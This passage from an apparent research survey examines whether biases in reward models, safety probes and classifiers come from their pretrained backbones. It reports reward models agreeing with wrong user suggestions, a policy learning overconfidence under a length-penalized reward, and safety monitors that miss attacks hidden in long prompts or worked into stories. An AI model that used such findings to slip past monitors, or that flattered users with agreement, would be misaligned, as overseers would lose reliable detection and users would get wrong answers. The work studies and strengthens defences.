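For agreement, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly, and counted how often it switched to the user's answer. The results before any correction were:

| Measure | DeBERTa | Ai2, Llama 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with padding (points) | +34.2 | −25.0 | −7.5 | −13.9 | −11.8 |
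| Change in accuracy with hedging (points) | −9.4 | −22.6 | −27.1 | −23.1 | −30.6 |
| Spread in accuracy across positions, maths (points) | 27.7 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 63% | 58% | 31% | 24% | 43% |

DeBERTa's accuracy on the maths problems rose from no better than chance to 84% when the correct answer was longer, whereas the four newer models did worse with padded answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that these efforts can overcorrect. A correction in fine-tuning is therefore the most likely explanation, particularly since the penalty for length appears with both Llama and Qwen backbones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that its baseline reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers.

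On RewardBench 2, though, the newer models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer responses may also be better, so this correlation doesn't prove a bias. The maths test may also be flawed, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes.

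### What changes with the backbone

The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models had the same training on different backbones, while the Ai2 and Skywork models built on Llama share a backbone but were trained differently. Comparing the two pairs gives a rough idea of whether the backbone or the training matters more.

In this small comparison, training affected length and agreement biases more than the backbone did. Changing the backbone moved the padding effect by 6.4 points and agreement with wrong suggestions by about 7, while changing the training moved them by 17.5 and about 28. For hedging, the two differences were nearly equal, at 4.0 and 4.5 points. Backbone size also seems to matter, since the smallest Skywork model had much stronger position and agreement biases than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version.

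One result follows the backbone more closely. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checked whether the level a reward model scored highest matched its accuracy. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model and 0.27 for Ai2's, but 0.18 for Skywork's larger Qwen model and 0.07 for the smaller one. Llama may represent its own uncertainty in a form that reward models can use more easily. However, there was only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the pattern.

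### Does a reward model prefer its own backbone's style?

Writing style is where inheritance would seem most likely, since a reward model might find text that resembles its backbone's output more familiar. *One Bias After Another* measures this with ten language models. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it computes how probable the text is under model $m$, then subtracts the median for the other nine:

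$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m} s_k(y \mid x), \qquad s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

Subtracting the median removes most of the effect of text that is predictable to every model. Dividing by the number of bytes makes the comparison fair between models with different tokenizers. If a reward model's scores rise with $\Delta s_m$, it tends to reward text in the style of model $m$.

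On 4,800 responses, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1 for each reward model. But all five reward models had their highest correlation, from 0.18 to 0.37, with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although none of them uses it as a backbone.

Correlations with the style of a reward model's own backbone were weaker: 0.19 for Skywork's Llama model, 0.11 for Ai2's, 0.06 for Skywork's larger Qwen model and −0.05 for the smaller one. The larger Qwen model had a higher correlation with Llama's style (0.17) than with its own backbone's. *One Bias After Another* cites a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models rank text from their own model family slightly higher on average, but these figures show no consistent preference of that kind. A shared preference for one model's style more likely comes from similar preference data, or from that style being correlated with better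 answers, and averaging the five scores would not cancel it.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The researchers also tried to correct the biases without retraining. They assumed that a feature such as padding corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of final-layer vectors. To find it, they took the average vector for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. If $p$ is this direction and $h$ is the vector for a response, the corrected vector is

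$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing of $h$ remains along $p$. Because the reward head is linear, with $r = w^{\top}h + b$, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

Removing a direction therefore changes the score only if the response's vector has a component along that direction and the head gives it weight. A feature that is present in the vector but gets no weight from the head has no effect on the score.

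This worked best for hedging, where the average loss of accuracy fell from between 9 and 31 points to within 4 points of zero for all five models. The effect of padding shrank to between 0.8 and 6.4 points, though for Skywork's Llama model it fell only from 7.5 to 5.5. The results for position were mixed. On the maths questions, DeBERTa's spread fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork's Llama model showed no improvement.

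The method failed for agreement with the user. A reward model should agree when the user is right, and the vectors for justified and unjustified agreement were hard to tell apart. Removing the agreement direction from Ai2's model made it accept wrong suggestions on the maths questions 89% of the time, up from 76%. Correct suggestions led it to fix its own mistakes only 28% of the time, down from 96%. The researchers expect the method to have trouble with writing style too, because style is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt.

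The corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. With a length correction, four of the five models also made better choices among 64 candidate answers to general questions, but Ai2's model made worse ones.

However, a chatbot trained on a corrected reward may learn to exploit another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on scores from Skywork's Llama reward model, minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They penalized length directly instead of removing a direction, but the same could happen with any correction aimed at a single feature. They also prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot show whether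 a bias has disappeared or shifted to another feature.

### Is the feature already in the backbone?

Removing a direction from a reward model doesn't show where the direction came from, because the final-layer vectors reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this by using sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionaries were learned from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, before any reward-model training.

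Sun and colleagues applied the backbone's dictionaries to six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B or its instruction-tuned version. The dictionaries described the reward models' activations well in the first ten layers but poorly in later layers, which they attribute mainly to fine-tuning. They then compared 500 pairs of answers with the same words, where only one answer in each pair had formatting marks. The features that responded most to formatting were concentrated in layers 1 to 3, where the dictionaries fit well.

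Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest items of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often has the more attractive formatting. So the reward models detected formatting with features the backbone already had, and those features affected their scores. Fine-tuning probably taught the models to reward formatting, since a base model doesn't output rewards. The ability to detect formatting is hardly a fault in the backbone, because any competent backbone would need to represent formatting to predict text.

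A model trained not to use a feature may still represent it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used linear probes and description length to examine classifiers trained to ignore known shortcuts. This training had made the shortcuts easier to extract from the classifiers' vectors. Later fine-tuning on unbalanced data could therefore make the classifiers rely on the shortcuts again.

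### Safety classifiers

Researchers have run fewer controlled tests of surface features in safety classifiers. One approach is to change only the detail that makes an input unsafe. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to remove only the unsafe detail, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture, from each image. After automatic and human checks, they had 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe image and its safe version.

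Eight models that read both images and text judged the images against a written safety policy. All eight were less accurate than on LlavaGuard, the dataset that supplied the unsafe images. The drop ranged from 0.2 points for LLaVA 1.5 to 5.0 for GPT-4o. The most common mistake on a pair was to call both images safe.

Some evidence suggests that the image encoder contributes. LLaVA 1.5 uses the image encoder from CLIP, which was pretrained to match images with captions, and LLaVA made more mistakes on pairs to which the encoder gave similar vectors. But these pairs may also differ in subtler ways, which would make them harder for every part of the system. The test also cannot separate a backbone's faults from those of safety training, because Helbling and colleagues prompted general-purpose models rather than fine-tuning classifiers. Separating them would require training the same classifier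 on several encoders and checking whether each version fails on the pairs that its own encoder confuses.

Another approach is to test a classifier on data from new sources, where the surface features of its training set may no longer help. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained jailbreak detectors on four collections of prompts and tested them on five others with different phrasing and structure. Some of the detectors used only the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, plus measures such as length and punctuation. When the training and test prompts came from the same sources, the best of these matched fine-tuned language models. On the new sources, all of these detectors had F1 scores below 0.43, and 72% of the attacks were confidently classified as safe.

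These detectors are not built on a pretrained model, so they cannot have inherited the fault from one. They learned which words and strings marked an attack in four collections, much as a probe can learn to react to trigger words. A classifier built on a language model may fail on new sources for the same reason, so that failure alone is not evidence of an inherited blind spot. A useful control would be to train a network of the same design on the same prompts, starting from random weights. Attacks that only the pretrained version misses would be better candidates for inherited faults.

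## What can a small probe on an unchanged backbone detect?

Training a probe doesn't change the backbone's weights, so a probe shows more clearly than a fine-tuned classifier what information the backbone supplies. But when a probe fails, the backbone's vectors may lack the information it needs, or the probe may have learned to use other information instead.

### How to train a probe

A researcher fits the probe to vectors saved from labelled prompts. A linear probe scores each vector $h$ with the same formula as a reward head, $w^{\top}h + b$, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the probe can't recover anything about the text that $h$ leaves out.

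A linear probe can also miss information that the vector does contain. Suppose a request is harmful only when exactly one of two features is present. The vector may contain both features, but no single direction separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the rule.

Conversely, too many directions may fit the training data. A vector from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so with 800 training prompts a linear rule can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The training method then determines which rule the probe learns. A support vector machine, for example, chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. This favours whatever separates the two training sets most sharply, which may not be harm.

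### Near-perfect accuracy that vanishes on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last layer's vector for the final token. Each training set combined a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of harmless ones, using at most 500 prompts from each. On unseen prompts from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. On other collections, the probes missed most harmful prompts. These results come from probes that used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as their harmless examples:

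| Backbone | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

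The probes classified most of the new prompts as harmless, and did worse on the larger backbone. The choice of datasets may explain much of this. The harmless prompts from Alpaca are instructions and the harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions are questions, so a probe could separate them by sentence form. AdvBench's harmful requests are mostly instructions, which such a probe would label harmless. Accuracy at one threshold also doesn't show whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. If they do, a lower threshold might have caught some of the AdvBench requests.

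Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, so high accuracy on these datasets doesn't require understanding harm. This doesn't show that the probes used the same words. However, probes on the backbone's first layer, where vectors mostly carry surface form, also reached 94% to 98%.

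A more direct test kept the structure of harmful requests but removed the harm. For example, GPT-4o turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy on these rewrites was only 8% to 37%, so they flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. Accuracy recovered when GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench scored 99.5% on the original data, 20.6% on the rewrites and 96.0% on the paraphrases.

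The probes evidently reacted to phrasing. The recovery may overstate how much, because the earlier results suggest that these probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmless, which happens to be the correct label for a paraphrased rewrite. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

### A missing concept or an easier feature?

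These failures don't show that the backbones lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. But a question about safety requires the backbone to compute an answer, which the vector at the end of an ordinary prompt may not yet contain. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask the models about the harmless rewrites, where the backbones might have made some of the same mistakes as the probes.

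The training data are a more likely cause. They included no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training did not penalize the probes for relying on phrasing, which is easy to extract.

Results from Mohammad and Bayazıt support this explanation. They used the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone but trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety data, and their method scored an F1 of 97.6 on HarmBench. A probe that caught only 29% of the harmful prompts could not score that high. But a linear classifier on the embedding layer, which encodes little beyond the identity of the words, also scored 93.1. Better training data can therefore fix a probe's benchmark results even if the probe relies on little more than which words appear.

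Research on image classifiers had already shown that a network can represent a feature well and still make little use of it. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues studied classifiers that had learned to rely on backgrounds, such as water behind waterbirds. They retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. This matched or beat more elaborate methods for removing such shortcuts. The earlier layers had represented the birds well enough, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

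### New heads on Llama Guard 3

In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. Meta designed it to detect content such as hate speech and advice on violent crime, but the researchers wanted to detect threats to AI agents, such as hidden instructions, data theft and requests that waste computing resources. They froze the model and trained seven small heads on its last-token vector, five for user queries and two for responses. Each head has one hidden layer of 64 units and about 262,000 weights, compared with 8 billion in the backbone.

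Their training data addressed the weakness in Wang and colleagues' datasets. For each risk, 74 language models wrote pairs of prompts, one risky and one harmless, that shared surface features. A head that relied on those features would get one prompt in each pair wrong.

The table compares Llama Guard 3's own verdicts with those of the new heads. The false-alarm rates follow from the published scores and the sizes of the test sets:

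| Test set | Recall | Precision | False alarms on harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 52.5% → 94.1% | 95.1% → 78% | 2% → 23% |
| Responses | 77.1% → 94.0% | 91.3% → 91% | 7% → 9% |
| Queries adapted from other benchmarks | 87.0% → 97.3% | 78.0% → 75.9% | 51% → 64% |

The largest gain in recall came with a tenfold rise in false alarms. Lowering the threshold on Llama Guard 3's original verdict would also have raised recall, but the study doesn't report by how much. The result for responses is better evidence that the vectors held useful information that wasn't reflected in the original verdict. Recall rose by 17 points while false alarms rose by about two points, and a small change of threshold is unlikely to explain that.

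The gain was smaller on data from other sources. The first two test sets were generated in much the same way as the training data, but with different prompts. On the third, the new heads flagged nearly two-thirds of harmless queries. The heads may therefore have learned some features specific to the generated data, as Wang and colleagues' probes did with theirs.

Llama Guard 3's original verdict was not meant to cover most of these threats. Its low recall partly reflects a different definition of "unsafe", so the heads extended its coverage more than they corrected its mistakes. The researchers also tried the reverse by training a head to detect harmful content using their own 9-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on agent threats. The head's F1 scores were within a point of the best of 13 other models on two tests.

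### Reading several layers

Most of the probes so far read only one layer. The method from Mohammad and Bayazıt reads every layer and summarizes the layers' harm scores in seven numbers, including the final score, the average, and the layer at which the score first becomes high. For jailbreaks, the score typically became high around layer 7 and then rose fairly steadily, while for social stereotypes it became high around layer 19 and rose less regularly. Two prompts with the same final score can therefore differ in the other numbers.

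On Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged an F1 of 86.3 over eight benchmarks, compared with 79.0 for the embedding-layer classifier and 82.0 for a method that compares activations at fixed layers. The three methods differ in more than the number of layers they read, so the extra layers alone may not explain the gain.

The extra layers also didn't close the gap with the best separate guard model on everyday moderation. The Llama-based probe scored 64.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, against 78.9 for the best guard, and 69.5 against 81.5 on OpenAI's moderation data. The paper puts the shortfall on these two benchmarks at 2 to 4 points, but its table shows larger gaps, even for its strongest backbone on the OpenAI data. That backbone, OLMo2-7B, did beat all four guards on a jailbreak benchmark, scoring 98.4 against the best guard's 96.9.

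### When a frozen backbone falls short

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares frozen and fine-tuned backbones in robot safety filters. A safety filter estimates from camera images whether a robot can still avoid a collision or other failure, and takes over from the normal controller if the risk is too high. The team trained filters on five pretrained versions of image encoders and one that they had trained themselves, first with the encoders frozen and then while also fine-tuning them.

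Over three simulated tasks, fine-tuning reduced safety violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. With the summary vector from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, the average number of violations per run changed as follows:

| Task | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot placing an apple in a bowl | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Car steering around two obstacles | 4.96 | 0.60 |
| Car reaching a goal among hazards | 48.62 | 30.68 |

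Some of the frozen encoders probably represented distance or movement in a form that the filter couldn't use well. In the third task, a filter built on a frozen encoder called R3M had 73.42 violations, compared with 61.06 with no filter. Fine-tuning reduced this to 48.52, but the car then reached its goal in only 32% of runs, down from 86%. A filter can avoid violations by being too cautious, so the reduction in violations alone overstates the benefit.

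Giving the filter more information did not always help. DINOv2 produces a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector. With the encoder frozen, the filters that used all the patch vectors had more violations on all three tasks than those that used the summary vector. The patch vectors cover the image in more detail, but Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the size of these vectors made the filter harder to train. A frozen backbone can thus contain the necessary information in a form that a small component cannot learn to use.

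### Probes in production

AI companies have run into this problem with long prompts. The simplest way to score a prompt of $n$ tokens is to average a linear score over all of them:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}h_j.$$

If a probe averages over every token in a prompt, an attacker's 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one nine-thousandth of the average. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, such a probe missed 99% of cyberattack requests in long prompts. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88% when it was trained on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training data cut this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

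The researchers found a solution that needs less compute. Their selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts, even though it was trained only on short ones. All these probes read activations from Gemini, so the earlier misses came from how the probes combined the scores, not from anything missing in the backbone. Taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a long prompt has more places where a score could be high. One variant flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

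Google's team also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose inputs the probes were meant to screen, to classify the same requests. Neither approach was consistently better. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. When another model had worked the request into a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run, so the researchers suggest using it for clear cases and sending the rest to Flash. In their tests, sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

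Reflection AI reported a stronger result for probes in November 2026. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a probe of about 350,000 parameters caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, while a separate language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe raised more false alarms than Kimi K3 on individual harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). It had also been trained on about a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi K3 was given a general prompt.

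Labeling each passage instead of each session greatly improved the probe's ability to locate harmful requests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained with one label per session scored 0.64, and an otherwise identical probe trained with one label per passage scored 0.90. The backbone's activations were the same for both probes. Training with session labels did not reward the probe for separating a harmful request from the harmless text around it.

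Even with this much training data, the probe did worse on data from actual use. At a stricter threshold, it caught 92.1% of harmful sessions generated by the company's automated attacker but 72.7% of those in deployment data. At the looser threshold, it caught 97.8% and 92.5%, but it also flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment sessions, compared with 2.5% of harmless generated ones. Real use may contain subtler cases or just different wording, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

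In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately fine-tuned classifier. A false alarm from the first probe therefore uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges when Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it intervene. During 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions. These results are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the probes would catch alone. Combining a probe with a classifier works best if the two make different mistakes.

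A probe's low compute requirement may be a more reliable advantage than any special access to the model's thinking. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original exchange, while others used activations from the same model processing a paraphrase, a reformatted copy, or the same exchange under a different system prompt.

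On the test with hints, monitors with the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The monitors were LoRA adapters that could read the whole exchange, so small probes might behave differently. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

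## Does fine-tuning overwrite or preserve the backbone's faults?

A probe leaves the backbone's representations unchanged, but most reward models and safety classifiers are made by fine-tuning, which can change those representations. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes and other social biases a model picks up in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour in the tasks developers later fine-tune it for.

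The early experiments seem to contradict each other. Biases in image models survived fine-tuning in one set of tests, but small changes in the data countered them in another. In text classifiers, changing the backbone's biases seemed to make little difference.

### Image models that kept their biases

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats did not. They then fine-tuned it on photographs without people, which gave no evidence for or against the link between people and dogs. The presence of a person still strongly affected the network's answers, whether the researchers had retrained only the last layer or all of them.

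A second network learned to classify faces as young or old from photographs with too many older men and younger women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women, it was still more likely to call men old. Adding equal numbers of young and old men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when only the last layer was trainable.

The third test used biases that nobody had created or amplified. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset that contains neither class. When they pasted the shape or the pattern onto test images, the fine-tuned network's predictions shifted, while those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not. Both networks had trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the sensitivity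 must have come from pretraining.

### Small changes to the data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited bias, but only in some cases. They pretrained one network to classify gender and three control networks to detect hats, fringes or chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 face photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

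The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than the controls on four of the eleven attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, and no more biased on the other seven. Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning photographs. The difference between the gendered network and a control disappeared at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

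Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of photographs while keeping the total at 1,024. In the original mix, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The results for a network pretrained without labels were:

| Women's share of people with the attribute | AUROC | Difference in false positives (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
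| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

Giving some of the existing photographs more weight also helped, but less than collecting new ones. At the equivalent of 30%, the difference shrank from 45 points to 34.

The original mix was unbalanced, so the 46 points combine bias from the fine-tuning data with any bias from pretraining. The table shows that better data can reduce the total bias, which is what a developer cares about, but it doesn't isolate the part inherited from pretraining. The experiment with growing numbers of photographs is better evidence of overwriting, because the pretrained networks differed and the difference disappeared.

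Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the link between people and dogs also survived when every layer was trainable. The content of the data probably matters more. A network that guesses from gender will make mistakes on photographs of men and women with and without earrings, and training will correct it, but a network that associates people with dogs makes no such mistakes for training to correct when the photographs contain no people.

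The kind of pretraining also seems to affect whether biases persist after fine-tuning. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) found that models pretrained with labels on large datasets were more likely to keep their biases than models pretrained without labels.

### Occupations and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, an older language model, with two tasks. In the first, a classifier read biographies from a set of about 400,000 found online, with the pronouns removed, and assigned each to one of 28 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers divided the share of women's biographies it classified correctly by the share for men's, using the original pronouns to determine gender. A ratio below 1 for surgeons means that the classifier missed a larger share of the women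 than of the men.

To measure the backbone's own bias, they compared how probable RoBERTa found sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon":

$$u_y = \log\frac{p(\text{she},y)}{\pi(\text{she},y)} - \log\frac{p(\text{he},y)}{\pi(\text{he},y)},$$

where $y$ is the occupation, $p$ is the probability of the full sentence, and $\pi$ is the probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by $\pi$ corrects for one pronoun being more common overall.

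The second task was closer to a safety classifier's. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to label comments as toxic or not. They measured harm by comparing how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", with how often it flagged harmless comments in general. To measure the backbone's bias, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about people from each group and scored how negative the completions were.

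The researchers altered the backbone in one of three ways before fine-tuning. They added random noise to its embeddings, replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased its pretraining, or removed the directions associated with bias from its vectors. The last method works much like the correction for padded answers in reward models.

These changes greatly affected the backbone's measured bias but had very little effect on the occupation classifier's. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gender gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the original gaps. After the debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. In the toxicity task, noise or a lack of pretraining reduced the typical bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew.

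A regression compared the influence of the backbone with that of the fine-tuning data. For the occupation task it was

$$\log(\text{ratio}_y) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u_y + \beta_2 s_y + \text{controls},$$

where $s_y$ is the share of biographies in occupation $y$ that are about women. The toxicity version used the negativity of the completions and the share of each term's mentions that were toxic.

| Task | Change in the backbone's bias | Associated effect | Change in the fine-tuning data | Associated effect |
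|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | $u$ lower by 0.3 | Ratio 0.5% higher | Women's share 10% higher | Ratio 6.5% higher |
| Toxicity | Negativity higher by 0.1 | False positives 3.7% higher | Toxic share of mentions 10% higher | False positives 6.3% higher |

The fine-tuning data had the stronger association in both tasks. For occupations, the backbone's effect was small and opposite to the hypothesized direction. But the regression may understate the backbone's influence. A handful of template sentences is a rough measure of what RoBERTa has learned about nurses and surgeons, and measurement error usually shrinks a coefficient.

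Equalizing the numbers of women and men in each occupation did not help, and the pattern of gaps kept a correlation of 0.94 with the original. This is some evidence against the data being the cause, but men's and women's biographies still differed in other words, which balancing the numbers doesn't change.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT and tested that explanation. They found the 75 words in BERT's vocabulary with vectors closest to "he" or "she" and removed them from the biographies. As before, balancing made little difference, but removing the words reduced the gender gap in every occupation. So changing the fine-tuning data can reduce bias in a pretrained model if the change removes the cues the model uses.

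### False alarms on identity terms

The toxicity task has a more revealing result. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, then trained RoBERTa both with and without pretraining. They compared the pattern of false alarms across terms with that of the original classifier:

| Comments with identity terms | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
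|---|---|---|
| Kept | (original classifier) | Correlation 0.64 |
| Removed | Correlation 0.93 | Correlation 0.09, not significant |

Steed and colleagues' classifier labelled the word "gay" as toxic even with no other text. The pretrained version raised false alarms on the word without having seen a labelled comment that contained it, so these errors must depend on what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. They suggest that RoBERTa had often seen the word used as an insult on the web, and that the classifier learned to flag anything that resembled an insult. But the version without pretraining learned the same bias from a few mentions in the labelled comments. The bias disappeared only when the classifier had neither pretraining nor labelled comments containing the word.

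The false alarms were both inherited from the backbone and learned in fine-tuning, which explains why changing the backbone had so little effect. If either source can produce a fault on its own, removing one changes little, so an experiment that alters only the backbone will make the backbone look harmless.

Removing only the toxic comments left the correlation at 0.99, even though every remaining comment that mentioned a term was harmless. The terms were rare in the dataset, so there may have been too few harmless examples to correct the classifier. The correlation can also stay high when the classifier improves, if every term's false-positive rate falls by the same proportion. In these runs, removing 10% of a term's mentions was associated with a 7.2% lower false-positive rate.

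### Models adapted only by a prompt

Developers can also turn a general-purpose model into a classifier or monitor by writing instructions for it, without changing its weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how far such instructions change gender bias in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each test sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide whom the pronoun refers to. The bias for each of 40 occupations is how often the model chooses that occupation when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female.

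The biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model, which is unsurprising because prompting does not change the weights. The size of the bias did change. In Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 36.9 points to 27.8 with instructions and to 25.7 when the prompt also contained three examples. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 22.0 to 9.9 with instructions alone.

A strong enough prompt could reverse the pattern in some models. When the prompt stated that most people in typically female jobs were men and most people in typically male jobs were women, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 9.3 points and the correlation with its original biases became negative. Falcon 40B's biases still had a correlation of 0.87 with the original ones when a similar prompt referred to all such people instead of most.

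Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning. The before-and-after correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, while the average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data thus reduced the bias slightly and left its pattern almost intact.

### How fine-tuning changes or spares a backbone

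Salman and colleagues explain the survival of biases with a linear model. It scores an input $x$ as $w^{\top}x$, and fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights $w_0$. Each training example changes the weights by some multiple of its own input vector, so after training

$$w = w_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i.$$

If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $v^{\top}x_i = 0$ for all $i$, and $w^{\top}v = w_0^{\top}v$. The model responds to $v$ exactly as it did before training, however long training lasts. The frozen embeddings of tokens that never occur in the preference data are an example. In a deep network, a change made for one input can also affect others, so the argument holds only approximately.

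Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that the untouched directions can also cause new errors. Consider a model with two input features, a single internal feature and a head $v$:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2).$$

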